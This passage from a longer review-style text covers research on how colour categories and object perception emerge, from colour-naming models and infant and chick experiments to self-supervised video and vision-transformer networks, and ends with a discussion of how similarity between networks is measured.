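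In *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026) used far more data and a different method. They simulated how human cones would respond to over 225 million pixels from 503 images taken in six countries. They left out images containing man-made objects, because people choose those objects' colours. Most pixels were fairly grey. Strong colours were rare but more common than they would be in a bell curve, and much more so in some directions of colour space than in others. Belsten and colleagues suspect that objects such as fruit and foliage are responsible.

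Their model works like a paintbox with a fixed number of basic colours **a**₁, **a**₂ and so on. It describes any colour **x** as a mixture that uses an amount sᵢ ≥ 0 of each, and chooses the amounts that minimise

½‖**x** − Σ **a**ᵢsᵢ‖² + λ Σ sᵢ

The first term is the error in matching the colour, and the second is a penalty for the total amount of paint. The model adjusts the basic colours to minimise the sum of these terms over all the pixels. With six basic colours, it produced red, yellow, green, blue, black and white. Shifting the four hues round the circle increased the sum, and a paintbox of teal, lime, orange and purple was also less efficient. With five colours, the model had no separate green, and with eight it added purple.

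The model also almost never mixed red with green or blue with yellow, although nobody had built in a rule against it. People don't see any colour as both reddish and greenish either.

This is stronger evidence than Yendrikhovskij's that the surroundings shape colour categories, but the result also depends on human cones and on the penalty for using paint. The researchers chose the number six, and photographers chose what to photograph. The model also describes colours as mixtures of basic colours rather than as categories with boundaries. It represents turquoise as partly green and partly blue, and does not determine which word a speaker should use.

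### Fitting a small vocabulary to colour space

Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal (2007) asked where the boundaries between colour words should go, given the number of words. They placed the survey's chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between nearby colours matches how different they look. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* explains that they scored each vocabulary for *well-formedness*, which is high when similar colours share a word and dissimilar colours have different ones.

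The chips form an irregular shape in colour space, with an especially large bulge at yellow, so a vocabulary's score depends on where its boundaries lie. If the chips were spread evenly over a perfect sphere, shifting all the boundaries round by the same amount would not change the score. The best divisions into three, four, five and six categories closely resembled the vocabularies of some languages in the survey, and real vocabularies usually scored better than shifted versions of themselves. However, Jraissati and Douven found in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* (2017) that the measure does poorly with eleven categories, the number in English.

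Nobody designs a colour vocabulary, so its fit to the space also needs explaining. Kay and Cook describe simulations in which artificial agents settled on shared colour words by talking to each other. Agents with the human ability to tell neighbouring hues apart, which is sharper in some parts of the spectrum than in others, developed vocabularies like those in the survey. Without any such constraint on perception, the universal patterns did not emerge. In an experiment with people, each participant learned colour words from the previous one, and fixing only the number of words was enough to produce realistic vocabularies.

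### The information bottleneck

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, explained the number of words as well as the boundaries. They assumed that a good vocabulary tells listeners a lot about colour without making speakers draw too many distinctions. A speaker sees a colour U but perceives it imprecisely, so what the speaker has in mind, M, is a spread of probability over similar colours. The speaker then says a word, W. The best vocabulary is the one that minimises

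F = I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

where I is mutual information, measured in bits. The first term is the vocabulary's *complexity*, the information about the speaker's meaning that goes into the choice of word. The second contains its *accuracy*, the information that the word gives a listener about the colour. The number β sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth compared with a bit of complexity. This is the *information bottleneck*, so named because everything the listener learns has to pass through the word.

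Suppose there are four equally common colours: crimson, scarlet, navy and cobalt. The speaker can't tell crimson from scarlet or navy from cobalt, so when shown crimson, they think it equally likely to be crimson or scarlet. With β = 1.03, four possible vocabularies score as follows (lower is better).

| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
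| One word for both reds, one for both blues | 1 | 1 | −0.03 |
| One word for crimson and navy, one for scarlet and cobalt | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A separate word for each | 2 | 1 | 0.97 |

The second vocabulary is best. The third is just as complex but useless to the listener, because the speaker can't reliably apply it. If the speaker's eyes instead confused crimson with navy and scarlet with cobalt, the third would be best. How often each colour comes up also matters. If blue things came up only once in a hundred conversations, a word for them would still lower F, but by less than a tenth as much.

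To apply the formula to real languages, Zaslavsky and colleagues had to supply three inputs.

| Input | What it describes | How they set it |
|---|---|---|
| The spread of each meaning | The eye | A bell curve in CIELAB, about as wide as the distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart |
| How often each meaning comes up | The speakers' needs, which may depend on their surroundings | One estimate for all languages, from the survey's naming data |
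| β | The speakers' preference for accuracy over simplicity | Fitted to each language |

None of the three describes the world directly. The researchers also tried estimating needs from the colours in images, but these estimates explained the survey results less well. Surroundings may still affect naming by influencing what people have reason to mention.

The survey's vocabularies all came close to the best possible trade-off. The researchers compared each with 39 versions of itself shifted round the circle of hues, and 93 per cent of languages did better than every shifted version. The fitted values of β averaged 1.03, so speakers seem to value accuracy only slightly more than simplicity. Small differences in β accounted for much of the variation between languages. As β rises from 1, the best vocabulary gains categories in roughly the order Berlin and Kay proposed. The formula predicts that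 speakers will be inconsistent in naming the colours around a new category just before and after it appears, as many are.

The prediction fails for the simplest vocabularies, which have words for black, white and red, whereas the formula first gives yellow a category of its own. Zaslavsky and colleagues also used naming data to estimate how often people need to mention each colour, so the estimate contains some of what the formula has to explain. To guard against this, they tested the estimate on languages they had not used to make it. When they instead assumed that people mention all the chips equally often, the vocabularies still came close to the best trade-off, but the mismatch between predicted and actual naming rose from 0.18 to 0.39, where 0 is a perfect match.

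The formula doesn't explain why β differs between communities. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (2022), which reproduced the main result, found that real languages cluster towards the simple end of the range of efficient vocabularies. It lists industrialisation and communicative need among the suggested reasons. Factories make many objects that differ only in colour, such as plastic bottles from the same mould, so people need colour words to tell them apart.

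### How often people need each colour

Twomey and colleagues estimated how often people need to mention each colour, separately for each language. They used the colours that speakers chose as the best example of each colour word, and assumed that this best example is the average of the colours the word covers, weighted by need. Suppose a word covers two colours, at 0 and 10 on a scale, and speakers put the best example at 3. The colour at 0 must then account for 70 per cent of the need. With many colours, different patterns of need could give the same average, so the researchers chose the most even pattern that fitted.

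Across 130 languages, including Berlin and Kay's original 20, they inferred that people need to refer to some colours, such as bright reds and yellows, up to 36 times as much as others, such as pale blue-greens and browns. They then predicted how speakers had named the chips in the survey's other task, which they had not used to estimate these needs. In 84 per cent of languages, the predictions were better than those that treated all colours as equally needed. The colour vocabulary of the Waorani people of Ecuador had seemed an exception because it fits the shape of colour space badly, but it fits well once the model includes the Waorani's own pattern of needs.

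The colours people most need to communicate about include those of ripe fruit that monkeys and apes eat in a Ugandan forest, while the colours of unripe fruit are among those people have little need to communicate about. The needs of a typical language's speakers differ from the worldwide average nearly as much as that average differs from equal need for every colour. Communities in the same type of ecological region had needs about 8 per cent more similar than communities in different types of region. Sharing a language family made no measurable difference, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

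Nobody has counted how often speakers of most of these languages mention each colour. "Need" here means whatever shifts the best examples away from the middle of their categories, which might include things other than the need to communicate. For example, some chips are more vivid than others, and people might choose them for that reason. Twomey and colleagues found only a weak correlation between vividness and average need. They also point out that speakers of all the languages saw the same chips, so vividness can't explain why need differs between languages.

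### Networks that name and sort colours

Artificial networks let researchers remove some of these influences. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one describes a colour and the other picks it out. The pairs developed vocabularies that balanced complexity and accuracy much as human languages do, but only when they had to use separate symbols, like words, rather than continuous signals. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient naming doesn't require human biology. That is a fair conclusion about efficiency, but the networks received colours as positions in CIELAB, a colour space based on human vision, so the information about which colours are alike still came from human eyes.

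In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (2025), Tucker and colleagues used a similar game, with the same estimates of perception and need as Zaslavsky and colleagues. They reported that limiting the complexity of the signals brought the vocabularies closer to human ones, so the limit changed the colour categories even though perception and need stayed the same.

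In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (2022), De Vries and colleagues looked for colour categories in a network that had learned only to recognise objects in photographs, without any communication. They gave it a new final layer, trained that layer to sort a few narrow bands of hue, and then tested it on the hues in between. The boundaries between categories stayed in much the same places whichever bands they used for training, and largely agreed with people's boundaries. Learning to recognise objects can therefore be enough to produce colour categories. But cameras record colour in a form designed for human eyes, and people had chosen both the photographs and the kinds of object to recognise.

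Models that learn from text as well as images have direct access to human colour words. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested five of them on 957 colour samples. All five used 21 common colour terms and did well on typical colours but much worse on less typical ones. Some relied mostly on basic words, and one of these called a wide range of samples "blue". Others added "light" or "dark". A model's language component affected its naming independently of how it processed images. Two models can therefore receive similar information about a colour and still divide the range differently because they learned to use words differently.

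### Rivals and partners

Several of these explanations depend on each other. Zaslavsky and colleagues need a description of the eye to calculate the best vocabulary, but that description doesn't determine how many words the vocabulary should have. Even Belsten and colleagues' explanation, which gives the surroundings the largest role, starts with human cones and a penalty on complicated descriptions.

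Regier and colleagues explained much of the pattern in colour categories by the shape of colour space alone, while Twomey and colleagues attribute part of it to how often people need to communicate about particular colours. Yellow stands out on both accounts, because it is prominent in colour space and people seem to need to communicate about it often. Recordings of everyday speech in many languages would help to decide between the accounts, because researchers could use them to measure need without relying on anyone's colour categories.

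The survey provides little evidence about how much the eye contributes to colour categories, because almost everyone in it has the same three kinds of cone. A better test would apply the same analysis to animals that live among the same leaves and fruit but have different cones. Belsten and colleagues suggest extending their method to other species and note that fruit flies appear to process colour in similar stages. If the method correctly predicted which colours a fly treats as alike, one principle would explain how both flies and people group colours, even if they grouped the same flowers differently.

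## Seeing objects: infants, newborn chicks and video-prediction networks

A bottle, unlike a colour category, has a clear edge, and pushing one side of it moves the other side too. Minds might learn to find objects from such clues, or they might start life ready to divide any scene into objects. Psychologists have tested these possibilities by studying infants and newly hatched chicks, and AI researchers have run similar tests on networks that learn from pictures and video.

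### Three principles and a rod behind a block

Elizabeth Spelke, an American developmental psychologist, proposed that infants identify objects using a few principles about how matter behaves. According to *cohesion*, surfaces belong to one object only if they are connected and stay connected as the object moves. According to *boundedness*, surfaces belong to different objects only if no connected surface joins them. According to *continuity*, an object moves along an unbroken path.

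Under these principles, a bottle is a single object because its plastic is continuous, and the moon isn't part of that object because nothing connects the two. But like any rule that relies on gaps, the principles can't separate a hand from an arm.

In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) tested whether infants use such principles, and compared three theories. Gestalt psychologists thought the brain innately tends to see the simplest and most regular arrangement, so infants should join surfaces that match in colour and line up. Jean Piaget thought children construct objects over their first two years by handling things, so a four-month-old should see only the visible surfaces. Spelke suggested that infants have an unlearned idea of objects as connected things that move independently. If so, they should join surfaces that move together, and might ignore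 colour and alignment.

The experiment used a black rod with its middle hidden behind a block. Four-month-olds watched it until they lost interest, measured as a halving of their looking time. The researchers then removed the block and showed each infant a complete rod and a broken one, with a gap where the block had been. As in the colour studies, infants look longer at what seems new, so an infant who had taken the rod to be whole should look longer at the broken one.

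The table gives the average change in looking time, in seconds, from the last showing of the old display to the first showing of each new one. Each group had 16 infants.

| What the infants saw at first | Complete rod | Broken rod |
|---|---|---|
| Rod sliding from side to side behind the block | +0.6 | +32.2 |
| Only the top end of the rod moving | +8.2 | +7.9 |
| Stationary rod behind the block | +3.5 | +4.6 |
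| Stationary complete rod in front of the block | −0.1 | +8.9 |
| Stationary broken rod in front of the block | +2.1 | −2.0 |

Infants who saw the rod slide found the broken rod very new and the complete rod hardly new. Infants who saw the stationary rod behind the block showed no preference, although the rod's ends matched in colour and lined up. The last two rows show that infants can tell a complete stationary rod from a broken one when nothing hides the middle.

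The infants had paid attention to the stationary rod. In a further experiment, Kellman and Spelke tested infants with two short pieces separated by a gap larger than the block. These infants looked at the pieces for 6.7 seconds longer than before, but did not look longer at the complete rod. They had apparently noticed the visible ends and assumed that the rod continued behind the block in some way, without assuming that the ends met.

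Later work mostly supported the importance of motion. *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth*, a follow-up from 1986, found that movement up and down, or towards and away from the infant, works as well as movement from side to side. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) found that the object itself has to move, since image changes caused by the infant's own movement don't have the same effect. *Gestalt relations and object perception* concludes that young infants don't seem to use matching colour and texture, smooth alignment or regular shape to perceive a partly hidden object as whole. But Smith (2003) found that alignment has some influence, since infants are less sure that a moving rod is one object if its visible ends don't line up.

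Spelke's theory explains these results better than the other two, but four-month-olds have already spent months watching things move, so newborns would be a better test. The results with newborns are mixed. In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues showed newborns a similar moving rod. They then looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two separate pieces. Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin found in 1995 that two-month-olds could perceive a single rod if the block hid less of it. In 2006 a group led by Eloisa Valenza found that even newborns could do so if the rod jumped between positions, as in a flick-book, instead of sliding.

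Newborns may fail the original test because they can't see the motion well enough. According to the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, infants begin to follow moving objects smoothly with their eyes and to use motion to judge depth at about two months. A newborn could therefore have the principle but lack the information to apply it. Alternatively, infants might acquire the principle as their eyes improve. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to control everything an infant sees from birth, which they can't do with humans.

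### Chicks raised with a single object

A chick can walk on its first day, and it *imprints*, becoming attached to the first conspicuous moving thing it sees and trying to stay near it. Researchers can hatch chicks in darkness, raise each one alone in a chamber whose only objects are images on two screens, and measure which screen it approaches.

In 2013 Justin Wood raised 35 chicks this way. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. In the first week, each chick saw one virtual object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, one screen showed this object and the other showed an unfamiliar one. Each object could appear from any of 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of which were new to the chick. Each chick completed hundreds of trials.

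The chicks recognised their object from both familiar and new viewpoints, even when the new view differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had seen before than the unfamiliar object did. They therefore weren't judging likeness by comparing images point by point. After seeing one object from a narrow range of angles, they treated many different images of it as one thing.

Wood and his colleagues then used the same kind of chick but varied what it saw. *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience* compared chicks raised with an object that moved smoothly and chicks raised with one that did not. Chicks raised without smooth motion were worse at telling their object from others and at recognising it from new viewpoints. Wood (2016), in *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, also found that recognition developed poorly without smooth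 motion. According to studies that Pandey and colleagues review, if an object moves too fast while a chick is learning it, the chick's memory of the object becomes distorted in the direction of the motion, and the chick no longer recognises the object reliably.

*A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* describes chicks raised with an object that appeared in only three positions, switching abruptly between them once a second. They did worse than the chicks in the 2013 experiment, who had seen 24 images a second. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the chicks in the newer study had also seen fewer images and half the range of viewpoints, so the abrupt motion may not have been the only cause. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks learned to recognise objects with surfaces but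 never line drawings of the same objects.

An earlier report said that chicks with equal experience of slow and fast objects prefer the slow ones. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, tried to repeat this and instead found a strong preference for fast rotation with objects like those in the original study. This removes one reason to believe that recognition needs slow motion, but it doesn't refute the claim, because what a chick prefers to approach is different from what it can learn to recognise.

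These experiments hold the mind fixed and vary the chick's environment, and the chick's ability to treat different views as one object changes too. This favours the view that the structure of the environment explains recognition. The results are rather different for objects that a chick can't see.

### Chicks in a world where objects teleport

*Object permanence* is the expectation that an object continues to exist when it is hidden. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) examines whether chicks learn it. The researchers raised eight chicks in a virtual room where nothing ever passed behind anything else, then tested each chick on more than 700 trials. When an object moved behind one of two screens, all eight chicks spent more time near that screen during the first minute.

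In a harder test, a screen slid across to hide the object and then slid back with the object behind it. Seven of the eight chicks went to the correct screen. They can't have just gone to where they last saw the object, because that was the middle of the room, but they could have found it by following the moving screen.

In the second experiment, four chicks grew up in a natural world, where an object that went behind a screen always came out from behind the same screen. Four others grew up in a world where it always came out from behind the opposite screen, as if it had teleported. Both worlds were equally predictable, so a learner that only picked up regularities would do equally well in either.

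After thousands of these events, all eight chicks still searched behind the screen where the object had disappeared, even though those from the teleporting world had never found it there. The chicks from that world behaved as though objects persist when in their world this was false, which is the pattern that would support a debunking argument. Chicks from different worlds responded the same way, so the explanation lies in the chick.

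Four chicks is a very small group, though each showed a clear preference. A simpler explanation is also possible, because going to where the object was last visible would produce the same behaviour. The researchers did not give the sliding-screen test to the chicks from the teleporting world.

An animal could have a built-in idea of an object without genes specifying that idea. Wood and colleagues point out that waves of activity sweep across the retina before an animal opens its eyes. These waves are connected patches that travel along continuous paths, so they fit Spelke's principles. Connections between neurons also grow stronger when one neuron fires just before the other, which helps the brain link events that happen in quick succession. An embryo might therefore learn about objects from patterns that its own nervous system generates. This learning may become hard to reverse once an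 early *critical period*, during which experience can shape the brain, ends.

Even this expectation depends partly on what the chick sees. Wood and colleagues note that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop poor object permanence, while jumps behind a screen have no such effect. The expectation seems to need ordinary visual motion to develop, but it doesn't adjust to evidence about what happens out of sight. Other visual tendencies are also partly predisposed and partly learned. Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2026), in *Predisposed and learned preferences for multipoint visual statistics*, distinguish the two kinds of preference in newly hatched chicks that had never seen anything.

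### Networks raised in the same chambers

Wood's chicks learned to recognise an object so quickly that it might suggest they needed innate knowledge of objects. To test this, Pandey and colleagues built virtual copies of the 2013 chambers. A simulated agent moved around each chamber, turning its head, and recorded images from its viewpoint. They then trained networks on these images alone, without labels.

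To test a network, the researchers froze its weights and trained a simple classifier to use its internal activity to tell the chick's object from the unfamiliar one. With 10,000 images from each chamber, five training methods gave average scores between 68.5 and 82.6 per cent on new viewpoints, where guessing would give 50. The next table shows, for three networks, how much of the performance came from training.

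| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 layers, trained on separate images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, trained on separate images | 76.1% | about 80% |
| 4 layers, trained on sequences | 52.5% | 77.2% |

These are *convolutional* networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Adding more of these layers improves the untrained network, so some of the ability comes from architecture. But the 10-layer network improved so much with training that it overtook the larger one. Pandey and colleagues conclude that built-in structure and learning can substitute for each other.

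They also trained transformers, which lack the built-in assumption about nearby pixels. These did somewhat worse than the convolutional networks but still reached the chicks' level. Both kinds of network tended to do well or badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

The transformers and the 4-layer network learned from the order of the images. Training makes a network's responses to successive images within a three-frame window more similar, and its responses to images from different times less similar. This idea has a long history in theories of vision. As *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* explains, the light reaching each point of the eye changes quickly, but the identity of the object in view changes slowly. A learner that looks for what changes slowly will therefore tend to find objects.

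For example, suppose one feature of a network switches between +1 and −1 on every frame, while another switches only when a different object appears, once every hundred frames. The average squared change from frame to frame is 4 for the first feature and 0.04 for the second, so a rule that penalises change keeps the second.

This explains why smooth motion helps. As an object turns smoothly, each view resembles the next, and a chain of small steps links the front of the object to its side. If the views came in random order, successive images would be no more alike than distant ones, so their order would carry no information about how the views fit together. The learning rule treats successive images as probably showing the same thing, though it contains no concept of an object. This resembles Spelke's principle of continuity, but as a way of learning rather than a belief about the world.

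At first, the comparison with chicks was not quite fair, because the classifier received labelled examples from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. So Pandey and colleagues repeated the test with labelled examples from only one range, and the networks still did better than chance. They also removed the labels and measured how well a network could reconstruct each object. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers reconstructed the familiar object better.

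Unlike these networks, a chick also has to choose where to go. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) gave networks a simulated body in the same chambers. These networks learned to stay near their object, much as chicks imprint, but mostly recognised it only from familiar viewpoints. Images from the chamber can therefore be enough to learn from when a researcher's program collects them and a classifier decodes the result, but the networks that had to do both jobs themselves performed much worse than the chicks.

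### Separate slots for separate objects

To treat something as an object, an agent must recognise it and have some idea of what the object will do next. Many AI researchers thought that a network would need to represent objects separately to learn this. A network designed this way has *slots*, blocks of numbers that each describe one object, and predicts how those numbers will change.

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, compared a model of this kind with models that represented the whole scene as a single block. They used the *violation of expectation* method from infant research to test five expectations, including that objects persist when hidden, follow continuous paths and don't pass through each other. Each set of short videos showed two possible events and two impossible ones, built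 from closely matched scenes. The researchers measured how far each video departed from the model's prediction, which they called surprise. A model passed if the impossible videos produced more surprise than the possible ones.

Training on 28 hours of video was enough for the model with slots to pass the tests for all five expectations. The models without slots showed little or no sign of the same understanding. Susan Hespos, a psychologist who wrote a commentary on the work, told Scientific American that learning from experience can achieve a lot but has limits.

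The comparison gave the slot model a large advantage. Piloto and colleagues supplied it with masks that marked which pixels belonged to which object and tracked each object from frame to frame, so the model never had to discover where one object ended and another began. The result shows that a learner can pick up physical regularities easily once somebody has divided the scene into objects, but not that a learner without slots is unable to divide the scene for itself.

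### Predicting video without slots

Three years later, researchers at Meta tested V-JEPA, a video network with no slots or masks. During training, the system hides large blocks of a video. Its *encoder* turns video into a more abstract description, and its *predictor* estimates the description of the hidden blocks rather than their pixels.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used the same machinery to measure surprise. If C is a short stretch of video and F is what follows, the surprise is

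S = ‖p(f(C)) − g(F)‖₁

where f and g are two versions of the encoder, p is the predictor, and the bars mean adding up the sizes of all the differences. In each pair of videos, the one with the larger surprise counts as the network's answer to which is impossible.

V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, a benchmark of simulated scenes. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, which is also simulated, and 62 per cent on InfLevel, which uses videos of real objects. Guessing would score 50 per cent. VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two large language models that take video as input, although the researchers had to ask them in words which video was impossible.

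The reason may be that most of what happens in a patch of pixels is unpredictable and unimportant. A ball 20 pixels wide covers about 0.6 per cent of a V-JEPA frame. If it vanishes, a network that predicts pixels makes a small error that is easily lost among its errors about flickering leaves or the grain of a carpet. A network that predicts its own descriptions of the frames can leave out the flickering, because nothing it has seen would help predict it. The encoder keeps what is predictable, much as a person describing a gas might record its temperature but not the motion of each atom.

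The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. VideoMAEv2 was trained on different videos as well as a different task. Its surprise was also measured as pixel error, so the network might contain more knowledge of objects than this measure can detect. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out pixel predictors learning intuitive physics.

They also compared five smaller V-JEPA networks with 20 untrained ones on each kind of event.

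| Expectation | Benchmark | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects continue to exist | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects follow continuous paths | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Objects fall without support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Objects don't change direction by themselves | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

The network showed no reliable gain for colour, collisions or *solidity*, the rule that one object can't pass through another. It had apparently learned much more about how a single object behaves than about how two objects affect each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, that the network may process too few frames a second, or that a learner may have to handle objects to understand how they interact. The last suggestion recalls Piaget and the child who learns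 about a bottle by pulling on it. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, also questions whether watching is enough.

The form of the gap-filling task made little difference. Hiding random pieces of the video instead of large blocks lowered the score on IntPhys by about five points. The choice of videos mattered more. Networks trained on instructional videos, such as cooking lessons, did best, while those trained only on short clips of hands moving things did little better than chance. A network trained on 128 hours of instructional video, about as much as an infant sees in two weeks, still scored above 70 per cent on every expectation tested in IntPhys. However, the network went through those hours some 2,000 times.

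The best V-JEPA network made fewer mistakes than people on a larger set of IntPhys videos. On paired videos testing whether hidden objects continue to exist, the network was wrong 4.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for people. On single videos in which a break in an object's path happened behind a screen, both did little better than chance.

The ability seems narrower than these scores suggest. Garrido and colleagues chose the length of video that worked best for each expectation, which raises the scores a little. V-JEPA also handles only three or four seconds of video at a time, so it can't remember an object for a minute as the chicks did. In June 2025, Meta released IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with more complex scenes. Most models scored close to chance on it, while people were nearly perfect.

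Garrido and colleagues conclude that intuitive physics does not require hardwired knowledge. Their results support this for the expectations that V-JEPA learned. They don't show that infants or chicks learn the same way, and the chicks raised in the teleporting world suggest otherwise. If V-JEPA learned only from videos of that world, where the outcome is just as predictable, its training would reward it for expecting objects to teleport. Nobody has reported this experiment, but it would directly compare a mind that adjusts to whatever it sees with one that doesn't.

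### Which patches belong together

V-JEPA's surprise shows that it can predict what objects do, but not whether it represents them as units. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked for such units in vision transformers that process still images. These networks divide an image into small square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. Li and colleagues asked whether one can tell from these lists if two patches belong to the same object, a property they call *IsSameObject*.

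They used a probe, trained on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. If x and y are the lists of numbers for two patches, the probe estimates the probability that they belong together as

σ(xᵀMy + b)

where M and b are numbers that it learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The important feature is that it multiplies x by y. Suppose a network marks the patches of one bottle +1 and those of another −1. The product of two marks is +1 if the patches come from the same bottle and −1 if they don't. Adding the marks gives +2 or −2 for the same bottle and 0 for different ones, so no single cut-off on the sum can separate the cases. Probes that multiplied did much better than a probe that added.

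Most pairs of patches in the photographs belong to different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6 per cent of the time. The table compares four large networks of the same type with that baseline.

| Training task | Accuracy | Share of the baseline's errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Give matching descriptions of different views of one image (DINOv2) | 90.2% | 64% |
| Name the main object (supervised) | 84.2% | 42% |
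| Match images to captions (CLIP) | 82.9% | 38% |
| Fill in missing pixels (MAE) | 76.3% | 14% |

Predicting pixels again produces the weakest grouping. A network can often fill in a small missing patch by continuing the surrounding texture, without representing which object the patch belongs to. But when a network has to give matching descriptions of two different crops of a photograph, it helps to represent the objects that appear in both. The networks also learned from different collections of images, so the task may not explain the whole difference. Still, their designs were similar and one of them hardly developed the grouping, so the design alone can't produce it.

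To see how fine the grouping is, Li and colleagues made an image containing two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2, early layers grouped patches by surface appearance, middle layers separated the individual objects, and later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. The later layers also contained less information about each patch's position, which would make two identical cars harder to tell apart.

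The grouping also seems to affect what the network does. When Li and colleagues shuffled the part of the representation that carries the grouping among the patches, a measure of how well the network could outline individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent, and the error on its original training task rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they moved each patch's signal towards the average for its object, the outlining measure rose to 37.0 per cent. They caution that they have not shown a causal link between the grouping and performance. Their method assumes that a patch's numbers divide cleanly into a part about grouping and a part about everything else, and shuffling could have damaged both.

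A result from October 2026 limits the finding further. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the grouping depends on the distance d between two patches of one object. The probability that a probe puts them together falls roughly as

c + a·e^(−d/ℓ)

where ℓ is the distance over which the signal fades and c is a floor that it never drops below. The same pattern appeared in two collections of photographs, in both DINO and CLIP networks, and with three types of probe. Binding is therefore weaker across large objects. It is also less reliable at separating two objects of the same kind than two of different kinds, and it groups the parts of an object with the whole.

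When a bottle fills the picture, two patches within its left half are usually closer together than a patch on the left and a patch on the right, so comparing pairs would make the left half seem a slightly better unit than the whole bottle. But the signal also strongly joins neighbouring patches across the midline, and neighbours first fail to join at the bottle's edge. A system that linked neighbours into chains would therefore find the whole bottle, as Spelke's principles do, since they depend on whether a connected surface joins two points. A probe that tests two patches at a time can't show whether these networks build such chains.

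### How much has to come from the learner

V-JEPA and the vision transformers show that a network can learn a good deal about objects without slots, but the training task matters. Both lines of research found little knowledge of objects in networks trained to predict pixels, and much more in networks trained to predict or match descriptions. In the experiments with chicks, the animals learned well from smooth motion but poorly without it. Learning about objects seems to require both a world of smoothly moving objects and a learner that can take advantage of it.

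Solid objects move smoothly almost everywhere animals live, so that requirement varies little, whereas learners can differ greatly in what their training or evolution rewards. In natural surroundings, differences between learners are therefore the more likely reason why one divides the world into objects and another doesn't. Once a learner does, the world strongly influences where the boundaries fall, because a bottle moves independently of its surroundings, but its left half moves only with the rest of it.

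The learners that did badly in these experiments don't seem to have divided the world into strange objects instead. Chicks raised without smooth motion recognised their object less consistently, and the pixel-filling network had a weaker signal. This fits the convergent reading, on which minds find either the usual objects or few at all. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the networks were tested only against human ways of seeing objects. Li and colleagues trained their probes on outlines that people had drawn, and the physics benchmarks test only events that people find impossible. A network that grouped the left half of every bottle with the table beneath it would have scored badly on both, and neither test would have shown that it divided the world into objects differently.

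## Large networks compared: design, training data and training task

Researchers can compare networks without using tests built around human objects, by checking whether two networks treat the same pictures as similar to each other. Hundreds of trained networks are available, with different designs, training data and training tasks, and they are the closest thing we have to a population of different minds. However, they may not have learned about the world independently, because people took most of the photographs and wrote most of the text they were trained on.

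### Scoring agreement between two networks

A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. The numbers in one network's list don't correspond to those in another's, so researchers compare how each network arranges the pictures relative to one another.

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* takes the k pictures closest to a given picture in each network and measures what share of them the two networks have in common. The score is the average share over all the pictures. *Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses the similarities between all pairs of pictures. The table of these similarities is the network's *kernel*:

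K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the network's list of numbers for picture i, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. CKA centres both tables so that each row and column averages zero, then measures how close the tables are to being proportional. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

The two measures can give very different answers. Suppose networks A and B each place six pictures along a line:

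| | Glass bottle | Plastic bottle | Dog | Wolf | Car | Van |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| **Network B** | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

The next table compares their scores with the average we would get by shuffling the pictures in one network.

| Measure | Score | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, one nearest neighbour | 1.00 | 0.20 |
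| Overlap, two nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| CKA | 0.25 | 0.20 |

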